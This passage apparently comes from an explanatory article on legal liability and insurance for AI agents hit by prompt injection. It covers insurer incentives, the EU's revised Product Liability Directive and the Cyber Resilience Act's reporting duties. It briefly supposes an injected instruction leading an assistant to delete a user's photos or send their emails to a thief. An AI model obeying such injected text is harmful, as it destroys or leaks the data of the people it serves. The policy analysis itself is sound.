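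Anthropic raises a much broader version of this concern in its prospectus, warning that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Most thefts by prompt injection would be far smaller. For extreme risks, Ball suggests collective insurance like the federally supported scheme for American nuclear power, since managers tend to put such risks aside instead of paying to reduce them.

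Insurance can also weaken incentives, because a company whose insurer pays for every theft has less reason to restrict its agent. Insurers usually limit this by making customers pay part of each loss, or by refusing to pay customers who ignored basic precautions.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. De Chiara and colleagues note that the directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. Ball wrote that Europe's new liability rules don't cover AI, but may have been referring to the separate AI Liability Directive, which the EU withdrew.

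The revised directive removes several obstacles that victims face in American courts. It doesn't let companies use a contract to avoid liability. A court can presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use, much like the rule Ramakrishnan proposes. A manufacturer also remains fully liable when a third party's actions contributed to the damage, so a provider couldn't avoid liability just by blaming the attacker. The provider could still argue that an agent isn't defective merely because some injections succeed.

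The directive probably doesn't cover data theft, though, which is the most common worry about prompt injection. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of personal data. If an injected instruction made an assistant delete someone's family photos, the owner might have a claim, but the directive probably wouldn't apply if the assistant sent copies of the owner's emails to a thief, because the originals would still be there. Companies can't use it to claim for stolen business files. Victims might be able to use data protection law or contract law instead, but those claims are often against the deployer rather than the model provider.

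The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers rather than providing for compensation. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities since September 11, 2026, starting with a warning within 24 hours. They also have to inform affected users. This could make silent fixes rarer, but only for vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks. Most of the well-known prompt injections came to light through researchers' private demonstrations, which wouldn't trigger either duty.

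Most of the act's other requirements start on December 11, 2027. They cover installed software, such as a coding agent, but probably not a chatbot used only through a website. One requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this might rule out almost every agent that handles untrusted text. Regulators are more likely to ask whether the maker closed the attack routes it knew about and limited what an injection could do, both of which providers already know how to do.
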